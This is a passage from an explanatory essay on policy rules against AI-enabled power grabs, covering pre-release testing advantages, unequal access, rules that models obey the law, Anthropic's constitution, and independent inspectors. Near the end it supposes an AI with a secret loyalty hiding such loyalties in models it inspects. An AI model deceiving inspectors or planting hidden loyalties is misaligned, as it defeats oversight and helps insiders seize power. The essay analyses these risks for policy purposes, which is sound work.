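Testing a model before sale could also give its developer a private lead. If research ran at ten times the old speed and the developer could use the model for research during testing, three months of tests would give it thirty months' worth of ordinary progress before the model went on sale. A stricter rule could ban most internal use until then, but the developer would have good reason to rush the tests.

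Equal access to a model doesn't give everyone equal power. The developer could run a million copies while a government department could afford only a thousand, or it could charge a price that nobody would pay. It could also sell a weaker version than the one it used itself. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic once had a policy that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but inspectors would still have to check that outside customers got the same model the developer used.

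Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. It would also require internal controls that made it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. The rule addresses the risk of insiders seizing power more directly than selling access does. If military models refused illegal orders, a coup plotter would again need human soldiers.

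Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, already includes a related principle. A comment on *When AI builds itself* quotes it as an instruction to avoid actions that would "concentrate power inappropriately or undermine checks and balances". Anthropic wrote the constitution, however, and can change it. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that developers should train such limits into their models, but that these are never a substitute for the democratic process.

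A rule that models must obey the law is also hard to specify. A military model might have seconds to judge whether an emergency order is legal, a question that may take courts years. Officials who controlled the legislature could change the law first and then give orders that the model would accept. The rule would also do little to stop a company from capturing politics by legal means, since a law-abiding model could help its owner grow rich and lobby politicians.

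Both rules need an independent inspector, and secret loyalties may be hard to find even with full access to a model. If the inspector relied on the leading developer's AI to examine that developer's other models, and that AI had a secret loyalty, it could hide a secret loyalty in the models it examined. Using a rival's AI would reduce that danger, provided a rival still had a comparable model.

The inspector would also become a target for anyone planning to seize power. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Dividing oversight among Congress, the courts and private auditors would make it harder for one official to misuse, but these bodies might take longer to respond to a developer that was getting far ahead of its rivals.
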